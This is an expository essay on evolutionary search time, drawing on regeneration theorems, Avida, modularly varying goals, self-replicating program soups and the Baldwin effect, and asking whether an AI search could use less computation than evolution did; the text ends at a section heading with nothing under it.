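Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution avoids an exponentially long search through a "regeneration process," in which some mechanism repeatedly supplies starting sequences that are a small, fixed number k of mutations from the target. Their main example is gene duplication. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the original keeps working and the copy is free to mutate. If the copy mutates into something useless, the original can be copied again.

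The search must start close to the target and be repeated from there. With only one search, the expected time is still exponential even from a close start, because a wrong first step usually leads the search off into the vast space of random sequences. Repetition doesn't help enough if each new start is far away. Repeated starts near the target allow the process to abandon failed searches until one of the rare successful ones goes straight to the target.

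The bound follows from the chance that a search goes straight to the target. Each mutation has at least a 1/(4L) chance of moving closer to the target, so a search makes k correct moves in a row with probability at least (1/(4L))^k. After L(4L)^k searches, the chance that all have failed is at most e^−L. For fixed k, this number of searches is polynomial in L, and Pavlogiannis (2014) writes it as L^(k+1) in *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, leaving out the constant factor 4^k. The bound holds even without selection before the search reaches the target.

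A sequence of 100 letters that is two mutations from its target has 300 neighbours, two of which are one step closer. From either of those, one neighbour in 300 is the target. The chance that two random mutations reach the target is therefore 2/300², or one in 45,000, so the search needs about 45,000 starts on average. The theorem gives a more conservative figure of 100 × 400², or 16 million starts, for near certainty. A blind search has to cover 4^100 sequences, about 1.6 × 10^60.

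For a 1,000-letter sequence at the same distance, the average rises only a hundredfold, to 4.5 million starts, while the number of possible sequences grows by a factor of about 10^542. The average rises much faster with distance. For a 100-letter sequence, it is 4.5 million starts at three mutations and 1.6 × 10^18 at ten. "Close" therefore has to mean within a few mutations, at least when nothing rewards the intermediate steps.

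Chatterjee and colleagues suggest testing this in the laboratory by disabling a known protein with k mutations in its gene, then counting how many fresh starts it takes to recover the function.

### Where the nearby start comes from

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objected that the regeneration process assumes what it has to explain. It works if the target lies near the sequences that duplication produces, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this. Wilke called the argument tautological, since it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where evolution can succeed. He also pointed out that duplication isn't essential, because a population on a local peak next to the target region produces nearby starting points through ordinary mutation.

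Wilke thought that mathematical models can produce almost any search time, and that only evidence can show which ones fit nature. He cited an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Those genes did not begin as copies of working genes, so some useful sequences must lie within a few mutations of DNA that never encoded a protein. Chatterjee and colleagues had said their process could explain such genes, but Wilke found no evidence for this in their paper.

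Wilke's objection limits what the theorem can explain, but the arithmetic still holds. The theorem shifts the question from how evolution searches a vast space to how far apart useful sequences are, which Wilke considers the main open problem. Part of the answer may be that useful sequences form chains. Suppose a 100-letter target is 20 mutations from the nearest existing sequence. Reaching it directly would take about 10^31 starts. If there is a working sequence every two mutations along the way, and each supplies the starts for the next search, the whole route takes ten searches of 45,000 starts, or 450,000 in all. Related proteins can end up very far apart in this way. Wilke mentions pairs whose sequences are less alike than two random ones, and others that fold into entirely different structures.

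Studies of RNA folding suggest how such chains could exist. Erwin (2017) explains in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* that many RNA sequences fold into the same shape and form large networks, which a population can cross one mutation at a time without changing the shape. Different shapes may lie only a few mutations from any sequence, but some are much harder to reach than others. Erwin compares the networks to countries, where a step out of Monaco always lands in France but few steps out of France land in Monaco.

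The argument fails where no similar earlier solution exists. The first nerve cells and the first proteins had no earlier versions to copy. Earlier structures may have supplied some of their parts, but the regeneration bound doesn't limit how long they took to evolve. Erwin also doubts that every novelty can be described as the result of a search through a fixed space, because organisms sometimes create new spaces of possibilities. In that case, the distance from the old solution to the new one may not be defined in advance.

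### Keeping the parts that work

A search can be short without starting near a solution if selection rewards every partial success. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) models this as a game in which a player has to guess a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. If the player guesses every letter afresh in each round, success takes K^L rounds on average. If the player learns after each round which letters are right and guesses only the others again, the average falls to about K log L.

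In Wilf and Ewens's example, the word has 20,000 letters, each standing for a gene, and K is 40. They derived 40 by assuming that a population with a million births a year produces about 250 new mutations in each gene, of which one in 10,000 is an improvement. That makes one improvement per gene every 40 years, so a round corresponds to a year of births. Each round corrects about one in 40 of the remaining wrong letters, and after about 390 rounds only one is left on average. Their full formula gives 414 rounds for the whole word. Guessing the whole word afresh each round would take 40^20,000 rounds, or about 10^32,041 (they print 10^34,040, which appears to be a slip). They acknowledge that chance eliminates many favourable mutations, so the real process takes longer.

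This is consistent with the exponential times found by Chatterjee and colleagues, because the landscapes differ. In the guessing game, every correct letter counts, however many others are wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues also studied a slope that covers the whole space, and found that the time is polynomial if c(1 + r^(N−1)/3) ≥ 1, where N is the population size and r is the factor by which each correct letter multiplies fitness. With r = 1.01 and N = 1,000, this holds for any c above about 1/6,900. Which result applies to real evolution depends on how far real slopes extend.

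Keeping correct letters greatly shortens the search for a phrase, even if the letters must be found in order. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) compares different search rules for METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, the phrase Richard Dawkins used to illustrate cumulative selection. At one guess a second, random guessing of all 23 letters would take about 10^25 years. If the player can fix correct letters in any order, the search takes about a minute and a half. If each letter counts only after the one before it is right, it still takes less than ten minutes. The time for such a single path grows in proportion to the phrase's length, L, as long as every step is an improvement. Arthur also found that if correct letters change back too often, the search becomes effectively random.

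Selection can also reward finished parts of a sequence, rather than every correct letter or only the finished whole. Pavlogiannis notes that the search time becomes polynomial if a sequence of length L consists of about L/log L parts that evolve independently and each part stays fixed once it is right. If 1,000 letters are divided into 100 parts of ten, each part has 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences, so finding the parts one after another takes about 10^8 trials instead of 4^1000. This is Moravec's point about designing in stages, and it has the same weakness, which is that each part must be worth keeping, or at least recognisable as correct, before the others exist.

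The mathematician Gregory Chaitin built a more abstract model, which Martin-Delgado (2011) describes in *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution*. An organism is a computer program, and its task is to approximate a number called Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. No program can compute all the digits of Ω, so there is always room for improvement. The k-th kind of mutation adds 1/2^k to the organism's current estimate, and the organism keeps the change only if the estimate stays below Ω. Chaitin compared three ways of getting N binary digits right:

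| Method | Number of mutations tried | N = 1,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | about 2^N | 10^301 |
| Cumulative evolution with random mutations | between N² and N³ | 10^6 to 10^9 |
| Mutations in the best order ("intelligent design") | about N | 1,000 |

Random mutation is therefore slower than perfect foresight, but the difference is very small compared with the time it saves over exhaustive search. No computer program can always tell whether an estimate is below Ω, so the model relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. Chaitin's result shows how powerful it is to accumulate small improvements when testing each one perfectly takes no computation, but in nature and in engineering, testing takes most of the computation.

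### Landscapes with no quick route to a peak

Cumulative search can fail even on a landscape that slopes upward everywhere if the path is too long. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) questioned the common assumption that a population soon reaches at least a local peak. The assumption is correct if each mutation is helpful or harmful regardless of the other genes, because a genome of n genes with two variants each then needs at most n improvements. But a mutation can help in one genome and do harm in another, so a population may have to make and undo the same change many times.

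Kaznatcheev used the NK model, in which each of n genes contributes to fitness according to its own variant and those of K other genes. He proved that for K of 2 or more, some landscapes contain starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long. He also showed that some landscapes with a single peak have a path of fewer than n steps to the top from every starting point, but a population that moves to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Neither result depends on an unproved assumption.

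A third result concerns PLS, the class of problems that ask for a local optimum and in which a computer can quickly check whether a given solution is one. Computer scientists generally assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all of these problems, and finding a local peak in the NK model with K = 2 is among the hardest of them. If the assumption is true, no process that runs in polynomial time can reach a local peak on every such landscape, even with recombination, large populations and random drift. The assumption is still unproved, since a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Algorithms that solve hard logic problems in less than exponential time do not refute it, because their running time can still grow faster than any polynomial.

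All three results concern worst cases, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. The largest landscape measured by experiment as of 2013 covered 418 of the 512 possible combinations of nine mutations, which is far too small to tell. Some evidence suggests that populations can keep climbing for a very long time. Strimbu (2019), in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, cites Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, whose fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. Strimbu also simulated a single-peaked landscape known to be hard for populations that always move to their fittest neighbour, and it appeared to remain hard under more realistic selection.

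These results have limited relevance to the comparison with machine learning. Evolution produced eyes and brains without any guarantee of reaching a peak, so an engineer who wants comparable abilities does not have to reach one either. The conditional result applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, natural or artificial, so it does not imply that evolution has an advantage over engineers.

### Baum's compact code

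The number of mutations separating two useful designs depends on how the genome encodes them. Baum argues in *What is Thought?* that evolution produced a compact program for building and running minds, made of parts that work in many situations. He argues that this program can handle new problems because it is compact.

Baum uses a version of Occam's razor based on counting programs. There are 2^n programs of n bits. A program that fails on a share ε of cases passes m random tests with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any bad program of that length passes them all is at most 2^n(1 − ε)^m. For programs of 1,000 bits that fail 1% of the time, and 100,000 tests, this is about 10^−135. A short program that passes so many tests therefore almost certainly works on new cases of the same kind. The bound is useless for programs of a million bits, because there are enough of them for some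 to pass by memorising the answers. The bound also doesn't cover different kinds of cases, but Baum claims that the world has a compact structure, so code that captures it remains useful when the task changes.

The size of the genome supports at least part of this thesis. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, a million times more than the 10^8 bits that Worden attributes to the genome, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one and must contain rules that cells apply repeatedly. Frank, Wilkins and Gardner (2016), in *Puzzles in modern biology. II. Language, cancer and the recursive processes*, describe development as a language that an embryo applies repeatedly, starting from a single cell, and argue that such an encoding speeds up the discovery of new traits. Erwin notes that building any animal takes roughly 18,000 to 20,000 genes. Animals differ in complexity mainly because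 they regulate those genes differently, which suggests that evolution put existing genes to new uses far more often than it produced new ones.

A compact code would shorten the distances on which the regeneration process depends. One mutation can be enough to lengthen a limb if the genome contains a rule for how long limbs grow, whereas a genome that specified every cell separately would need thousands of coordinated mutations. Similarly, mutations in Chaitin's model are short programs, and the program that flips every bit of an organism is about as short as the one that flips a single bit, so a large but orderly change is about as likely as a small one.

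Compactness can also make improvement harder, because a mutation in a rule that many organs share changes all of them, and a change that improves one may harm the others. The evidence from genome size also supports only part of Baum's claim. It shows that the genome reuses its rules, but not that those rules are especially good for evolving intelligence or would suit an artificial neural network.

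### What an algorithm has to share with evolution

The results on discovery time do not depend on DNA, and most do not require a population. Arthur's letter-guessing search, for example, changes a single sequence in place. He reduces cumulative selection to three conditions: a system varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. His examples include neural networks.

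To benefit from regeneration, an algorithm has to keep a working solution intact while it alters a copy, and return to the original as often as necessary. A program can do this easily by saving a network's parameters and reloading them exactly. The algorithm also needs a test that recognises success. Finally, the new target must lie only a few of the algorithm's own steps from the old solution, which is the hard requirement to meet. Two networks with similar abilities may have entirely different parameters, and a distance of two mutations has no direct counterpart in gradient descent, which changes every parameter at once. The polynomial bound therefore does not apply numerically to neural networks. Experiments are needed to determine whether starting from an earlier solution saves trials, both in digital evolution and in large models that learn new tasks after general training.

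Evolution reused its own solutions throughout, so reuse does not automatically let a computer search use less computation than evolution did. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for a process that already duplicated genes, kept working organs and built on earlier nervous systems. A computer search without these features could need far more computation, and one that only copies them would need about as much. To use less, engineers have to reuse more than evolution could. Animals inherit almost all their genes from their ancestors, so an octopus cannot acquire a useful circuit from a crow, and a solution that dies out is lost. An engineer can store every solution a search has found, combine parts from unrelated ones and start the next search from whichever is closest to the new goal.

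## Simulations of reuse in digital evolution

Theory shows that reuse can shorten a search enormously if useful designs lie close together, but not how often they do. Researchers can measure this with digital evolution, in which they evolve populations of small programs or circuits, record every ancestor, and repeat the experiment with one condition changed.

### A logic function built from simpler ones

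The best-known experiment used Avida, a software platform in which self-copying programs mutate and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether such programs could evolve EQU ("equals"), a function that takes two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

An Avida program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. Only one kind, nand, performs logic. It returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, more than any other function of one or two inputs, plus many other instructions to move the data. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

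Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors introduced about 0.2 mutations per offspring. A program that performed a logic function received more processing time and so reproduced faster. The two simplest functions each doubled its speed, six others multiplied it by 4 to 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's reproduction time. The researchers then removed some of the rewards:

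| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, each of which left out a different one of the simpler functions or a different pair of them. EQU evolved at least once in each environment, so no particular function or pair was necessary. The overall success rate of 34% was lower than the 46% in the full environment, but the difference could be due to chance.

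The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations given all the rewards. Their genomes tended to be smaller, so they reproduced faster. The populations given all the rewards had at least one success for every 27 million genomes tested, while those rewarded only for EQU had none in more than a billion. If each genome counts as an independent trial, these totals imply with 95% confidence that the simpler rewards reduced the number of genomes needed per success at least 13-fold or so, but they set no upper limit on the reduction.

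Lenski and colleagues also traced how one population came to perform EQU. The function appeared after 111 generations in which the offspring differed from its parent, in a genome of 60 instructions. The researchers disabled each instruction in turn and found that EQU needed 35 of them. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program still performed. Eight of the 35 came from the original ancestor. The other 27 evolved later, 26 of them before any program in the lineage could perform EQU.

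In 19 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the first program with EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four it differed by two. A genome of 60 instructions has 1,500 possible single substitutions. If all 3,600 programs in a population carried that genome, copying errors would produce about 540 substitutions per generation, so a particular one would appear within a few generations. Such a population keeps supplying new starting points close to the target, as the regeneration theorem requires.

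Of the 111 steps, however, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genome, but one of their offspring acquired EQU through the next mutation. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected those mutations.

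Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built from useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that complex features can evolve at all, but an engineer still has to decide which simpler abilities to reward. Other organisms might provide some of the selection pressure instead. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* used Avida to study how competition between evolving organisms can lead to complex functions.

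The control in the last row of the table also removes two effects at once, because without rewards for simpler functions, selection neither preserves their instructions nor favours lineages that are getting closer to EQU. The overlap between instructions is good evidence that the successful programs reused old parts, but it doesn't show how much of the saving came from having those parts. Researchers could test this by starting populations from programs that already perform the simpler functions, rewarding only EQU, and comparing them with populations that start from the original ancestor.

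### Goals that change but share parts

In Avida, the simpler functions and EQU earned rewards side by side. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, instead changed the goal during the run. In a 2005 study, they evolved circuits made of nand gates to compute a function of four inputs. One pair of goals was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Both goals need the same two XOR results and differ only in how they combine them. Kashtan and Alon called such goals modularly varying. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution usually produced tangled circuits with no clear parts. When it alternated every 20 generations, evolution produced circuits with a separate module for each XOR, and a few mutations were then enough to switch from one goal to the other.

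In 2007, Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon measured how varying the goal affects the speed of simulated evolution, as described in the announcement *Computer simulation shows how evolution may have speeded up* (2007). They defined the speedup as the number of generations a population needs to reach a fixed goal, divided by the number it needs to reach the same goal when goals vary. They found that harder goals, meaning those that took more generations when fixed, had larger speedups. For example, if one goal took 1,000 generations when fixed and 200 when goals varied, the speedup would be 5. If a harder goal took 100,000 and 2,000, the speedup would be 50.

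*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Under a fixed goal, the population spends most of its time crossing a plateau where fitness hardly changes. When the goal switches, the same region becomes a steep slope, because designs that were almost equally fit under the first goal differ greatly in fitness under the second. Alternating between the goals gives the population a slope to climb toward the modular design.

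An eigenvalue measures how strongly selection pushes the population in a given direction, and the time to settle in that direction is roughly one divided by the eigenvalue. If switching goals raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.1, the time falls from about 1,000 units to 10, a hundredfold speedup. If the plateau were ten times flatter, with an eigenvalue of 0.0001, the fixed goal would take about 10,000 units and switching would still reduce that to 10, a thousandfold speedup. Harder goals therefore gain more from switching. Selection favours the modular design because it can adapt quickly to both goals, although it is slightly worse than the best design for either one.

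In the solvable model, switching between random goals that share no parts usually gave no speedup and no modules. This control kept the goals changing but removed the shared subgoals, so it is good evidence that the shared subgoals matter. *Facilitated Variation* reached a similar conclusion by examining the evolved genomes. They contained "trigger" positions, where a small mutation changed one module substantially and left the others almost unaffected. The genomes therefore carried information about past goals, which helped only with new goals related to the past ones.

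Other simulations show that populations can adapt to changing conditions without becoming modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites that kept changing each other's target. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the host's traits were involved in the contest. The networks still produced innovations because they were sensitive to mutation. *How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving* (Cowing, 2025) describes a University of Michigan study, announced in March 2025, in which evolution itself became better at producing useful changes. According to ScienceAlert, populations that alternated between new and familiar environments reached genomes in which single mutations could switch them between the traits each environment required. They also maintained much higher mutation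 rates when the environment changed at an intermediate pace. A faster response to a familiar goal may therefore come partly from trying more mutations rather than from reusing parts.

Modularity can also evolve without changing goals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) penalised each connection in evolving networks. Selection favoured networks that performed well with few connections, while in the control it favoured performance alone. The penalised networks became significantly more modular and adapted more readily to new tasks. An engineer can impose such a penalty without knowing a task's subgoals, but it will help later searches only if the resulting modules are useful for the new goals.

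### Mutations biased toward simple changes

Changing goals and connection costs affect which designs survive, while another approach changes which mutations occur. In Chaitin's model of evolving programs, orderly changes are likely because short programs can produce them. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, approximated this idea in a form that a computer can run.

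The simulations evolved square grids of zeros and ones, each of which recorded the connections in a small network. A run began with a random grid, and a grid's fitness depended on how many of its cells differed from a target grid. At each stage, the program drew mutations that changed one or two cells until one improved the grid. In the control, all possible mutations were equally likely. In the other version, the probability of a mutation halved with each additional bit of estimated algorithmic complexity in the resulting grid. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so regular patterns have low complexity and random ones have high.

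The table gives the average number of mutations tried before a grid matched its target. The first three targets are 8 by 8 grids. The complete graph connects every node to every other, and the star connects one central node to all the rest. The last target is the ERBB signalling network, a real biological network that helps control cell division.

| Target | Cells changed per mutation | Equal probabilities | Biased toward simplicity |
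|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 216 | 76 |
| Complete graph | up to 2 | 1,828 | 68 |
| Grid-shaped network | 1 | 216 | 163 |
| Grid-shaped network | up to 2 | 1,799 | 820 |
| Star | 1 | 217 | 173 |
| Star | up to 2 | 1,812 | 1,027 |
| ERBB network | 1 | 1,223 | 1,722 |

The bias gave a 27-fold speedup on the simplest target with the larger set of mutations, but much smaller gains on the other two regular targets. It slowed the search for most random targets and for the ERBB network, whose estimated complexity is fairly high. Every correct cell raises fitness in this task, so even the unbiased search can improve step by step. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the bias would affect a search on a fitness plateau.

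The bias works by preserving regular structures once they appear. A mutation that breaks one is unlikely because it makes the grid more complex. This is a form of reuse, but it also preserves structures that don't belong in the target. The results in the table come from runs that never drew the same failed mutation twice within a stage. When Hernández-Orozco and colleagues allowed repeated draws, 45 of 100 biased runs toward the grid-shaped network got stuck, compared with none of the unbiased ones. For the ERBB network, they reduced the problem by applying the bias only within a randomly chosen block of 4 by 4 cells. This search took 979 mutations on average, a fifth fewer than the unbiased search.

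Another control replaced algorithmic complexity with Shannon entropy, a simpler measure based on how often symbols or blocks occur. This gave no significant speedup on the star. The speedup therefore depends on which complexity measure is used and how well it matches the target.

The mutation counts also leave out calculating the probabilities, which Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe as the most resource-intensive step. One set of experiments on 16 by 16 grids took more than 12 days on a single processor core. The researchers justify the omission by arguing that physical processes might produce simple changes more often without any calculation. That may be true in nature, but an engineer has to run the calculation, so fewer mutations do not necessarily mean less computation.

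### Self-copying programs from random code

Avida begins with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied whether such programs can arise from random code without a fitness function. They used BFF, which extends Brainfuck, a programming language with very few commands. A typical "soup" began with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions.

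In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then cut it in half again. The instructions and the data share the same bytes, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. Most interactions did little, but a program that copied itself over its partners could spread through the whole soup. The researchers detected such a takeover by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. They carried out 1,000 runs under each of these conditions:

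| Condition | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard soup, with occasional random mutations | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Standard soup, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Soup with one hand-written self-copier added | 128 | 22% |
| No mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs suggest that few soups contained a successful self-copier from the start. The runs without mutations show that self-copiers could arise without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. But these controls do not show that interaction finds self-copiers faster than random changes would, because none of them removed interaction and kept the random changes.

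Two members of the team later ran that comparison with three colleagues. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a detector that tests directly whether a program can copy itself, so they could record the first self-copier even if it soon died out. They compared the interacting soup with programs generated at random:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before a self-copier appeared |
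|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Random, with half the bytes either instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a program can use it to find the start of its partner. Interaction did six times better than uniform random sampling, but worse than random sampling with better byte frequencies. One of those sets of frequencies came from the soup itself, so that result is partly due to the soup. The last two sets used only a designer's knowledge of the language and did even better.

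Knierim and colleagues also tested random mutation at rates closer to those at which interaction changes the soup. With one byte in 200 replaced per round, the best set of byte frequencies still needed tests of only 1.9 million programs, compared with 950 million when all byte values were equally likely. Most of the advantage therefore came from choosing which bytes to try. These figures count programs tested, not the computation used to run them.

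According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had earlier found that random search could produce self-copying programs in the language Lisp, and that evolution could then improve them.

Even if interaction is not an unusually good search method, self-copiers might still depend on programs combining pieces that earlier programs had copied. Knierim and colleagues tested this by restricting mergers, in which a program copies together bytes that no program had copied together before. They limited how many layers of earlier mergers a piece could contain, or how many different pieces it could come from. Even at a limit of two, self-copiers appeared only somewhat more slowly, although the limits stopped them from taking over the soup. When the researchers blocked copying completely, self-copiers still appeared, but far more slowly. Limiting mergers keeps the language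 and the interactions but removes most of the reuse, so these results are strong evidence that repeated merging did not cause the first self-copiers to appear.

Reuse may still be important in other systems, because self-copiers in BFF can be very short, and random sampling works well for short targets. Knierim and colleagues still think that biology benefits greatly from recombination and the transfer of genes between species, but they no longer consider BFF's interactions a good model of either. They say that finding a good computational version is still an open problem.

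### The choice of language

The instruction set can make self-copying almost inevitable or practically impossible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself to the partner program. About one random program in 256 begins with that byte, so a soup of 131,072 would contain about 500 such programs. Self-copying programs took over nearly all the Forth soups within 1,000 epochs. Programs that copied all 64 bytes evolved by building on the one-byte copier, a clear case of reuse. As a control, one could remove the one-byte copier from the language and check whether the 64-byte copiers still appear as quickly.

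By contrast, no self-copiers appeared in random soups of SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, or of a modified version of it, even after billions of program runs. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in the modified version. In both versions, a hand-written self-copier often took over quickly when they added it to a soup. There are about 10^60 strings of 25 bytes, and although many may be able to copy themselves, there was no apparent route from a random soup to any of them. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest self-copier is a major factor in whether self-copiers arise, though not the only one.

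The choice of language matters in Avida too. Its programmers supplied a nand instruction, a command for copying instructions, and an ancestor with 35 spare instructions where new functions could evolve. They also ranked the logic functions by the number of nands each one needs, and set the rewards accordingly. With this preparation, a run takes only about 10^10 Avida instructions, and roughly half the runs reach EQU. That figure doesn't include the knowledge used to design the list of rewards. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for general intelligence, and an engineer who had to find one by trial and error would have to include that search in the total computation.

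## Learning within a lifetime and evolving the learning rule

Avida's designers had to reward each step towards EQU because its programs do not learn. Evolution in animals is a slow search that contains a much faster one, because each animal learns during its life. The outer loop is the slow search over genomes or learning rules, in which each trial is a whole individual. The inner loop is the learning within a lifetime. Training a neural network is also an inner loop, and a programmer who tries several network designs and keeps the best is running an outer loop by hand.

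Nested loops take a lot of computation because every trial in the outer loop requires a run of the inner one. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution counts only neural activity, all of which happened within animals' lifetimes. At her figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. If an engineer could write down a good learning rule, running it once might therefore take 17 orders of magnitude less computation than rerunning evolution.

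### How learning turns a peak into a slope

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution even if offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. An animal that learns a useful behaviour is more likely to survive and pass on the genes that made it able to learn that behaviour. Later generations may then evolve to do the same thing by instinct. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) tested this idea, known as the Baldwin effect, on a problem designed to be as hard as possible for ordinary selection.

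Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) settings is useful, and a setting with 19 connections right is worth no more than one with none right. Each connection has its own gene, which can fix it correctly (1), fix it wrongly (0) or leave it open (?). The organism repeatedly sets its open connections at random and stops if it finds the useful setting.

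Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each can make up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, half of the genes are open, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. An organism that succeeds after i guesses has a fitness of 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. With k open genes and no wrong ones, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^k, which gives these averages:

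| Open connections (the rest correct) | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |

Without learning, fitness is 1 everywhere except at the peak. With learning, each additional correct gene raises average fitness, so selection can favor partial progress toward the peak. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, but those that succeed have many more offspring. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, leaving roughly 55% of genes correct and 45% open. Turney reports that average fitness is then about 11.6.

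The last open genes disappear slowly because an individual that can learn the correct settings is almost as fit as one born with them. Replacing five open genes with correct ones raises average fitness only from 19.4 to 20. Turney reports that when Inman Harvey ran the model for 500 generations, the share of open genes kept falling but never reached zero.

Houghton showed that cooperation can also create such a slope. He replaced learning with cooperation in groups of four, where a group succeeds if, at each of the 20 positions, at least one member has the correct gene. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then much more slowly, because a group whose members each have 16 correct genes already succeeds 97% of the time. In both models, individuals benefit from an incomplete solution. Houghton notes that neither mechanism would help an organ such as an eye evolve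 if a small part of it were useless.

### Counting the guesses

Hinton and Nowlan's population produced far fewer than a million organisms, but a thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation. A program that tested every combination of the 20 settings once would be certain to find the answer in about as many tests. The model therefore shows how learning can help evolution, but it isn't an efficient way to search for 20 settings on a computer.

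*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) also challenged the claim that evolution needed learning to solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem. Hinton and Nowlan had reported that populations without learning never solved it, and reasoned that mating would break up the correct genome as soon as it appeared. Santos and colleagues calculated that when a correct genome mates with a random one, the offspring is correct about one time in 19. Because the correct genome has 20 times the normal fitness, it produces slightly more than one correct offspring on average and can spread. In their simulations of 1,000 organisms without learning, the correct genome took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs.

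A larger population without learning did much better. With 100,000 organisms, the correct genome took over after 28 generations on average, about as fast as in the original model with learning. Santos and colleagues concluded that testing 100,000 genomes per generation was as effective as making 1,000,000 guesses, so one extra genome was worth ten guesses.

Whether learning saves resources depends on how much a guess requires compared with a new organism. Raising an animal takes far more time and energy than ten attempts at a behaviour, which supports Hinton and Nowlan's argument that learning makes evolution more efficient. On a computer, scoring a new genome may take no more computation than scoring a guess, and then the population without learning does better. But if scoring a genome requires simulating a long life, each guess within that life may take little computation by comparison.

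The numbers in the original model also happened to suit learning. An average organism had ten open connections, with 1,024 possible settings, and could make 1,000 guesses. According to Santos and colleagues, with 30 connections and the same number of guesses, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that a learning method that can exploit partial success would do better than random guessing. Learning also helps only if the organism can recognise success, an ability that had to evolve first and that an engineer has to provide in an artificial system.

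### What fits in a genome

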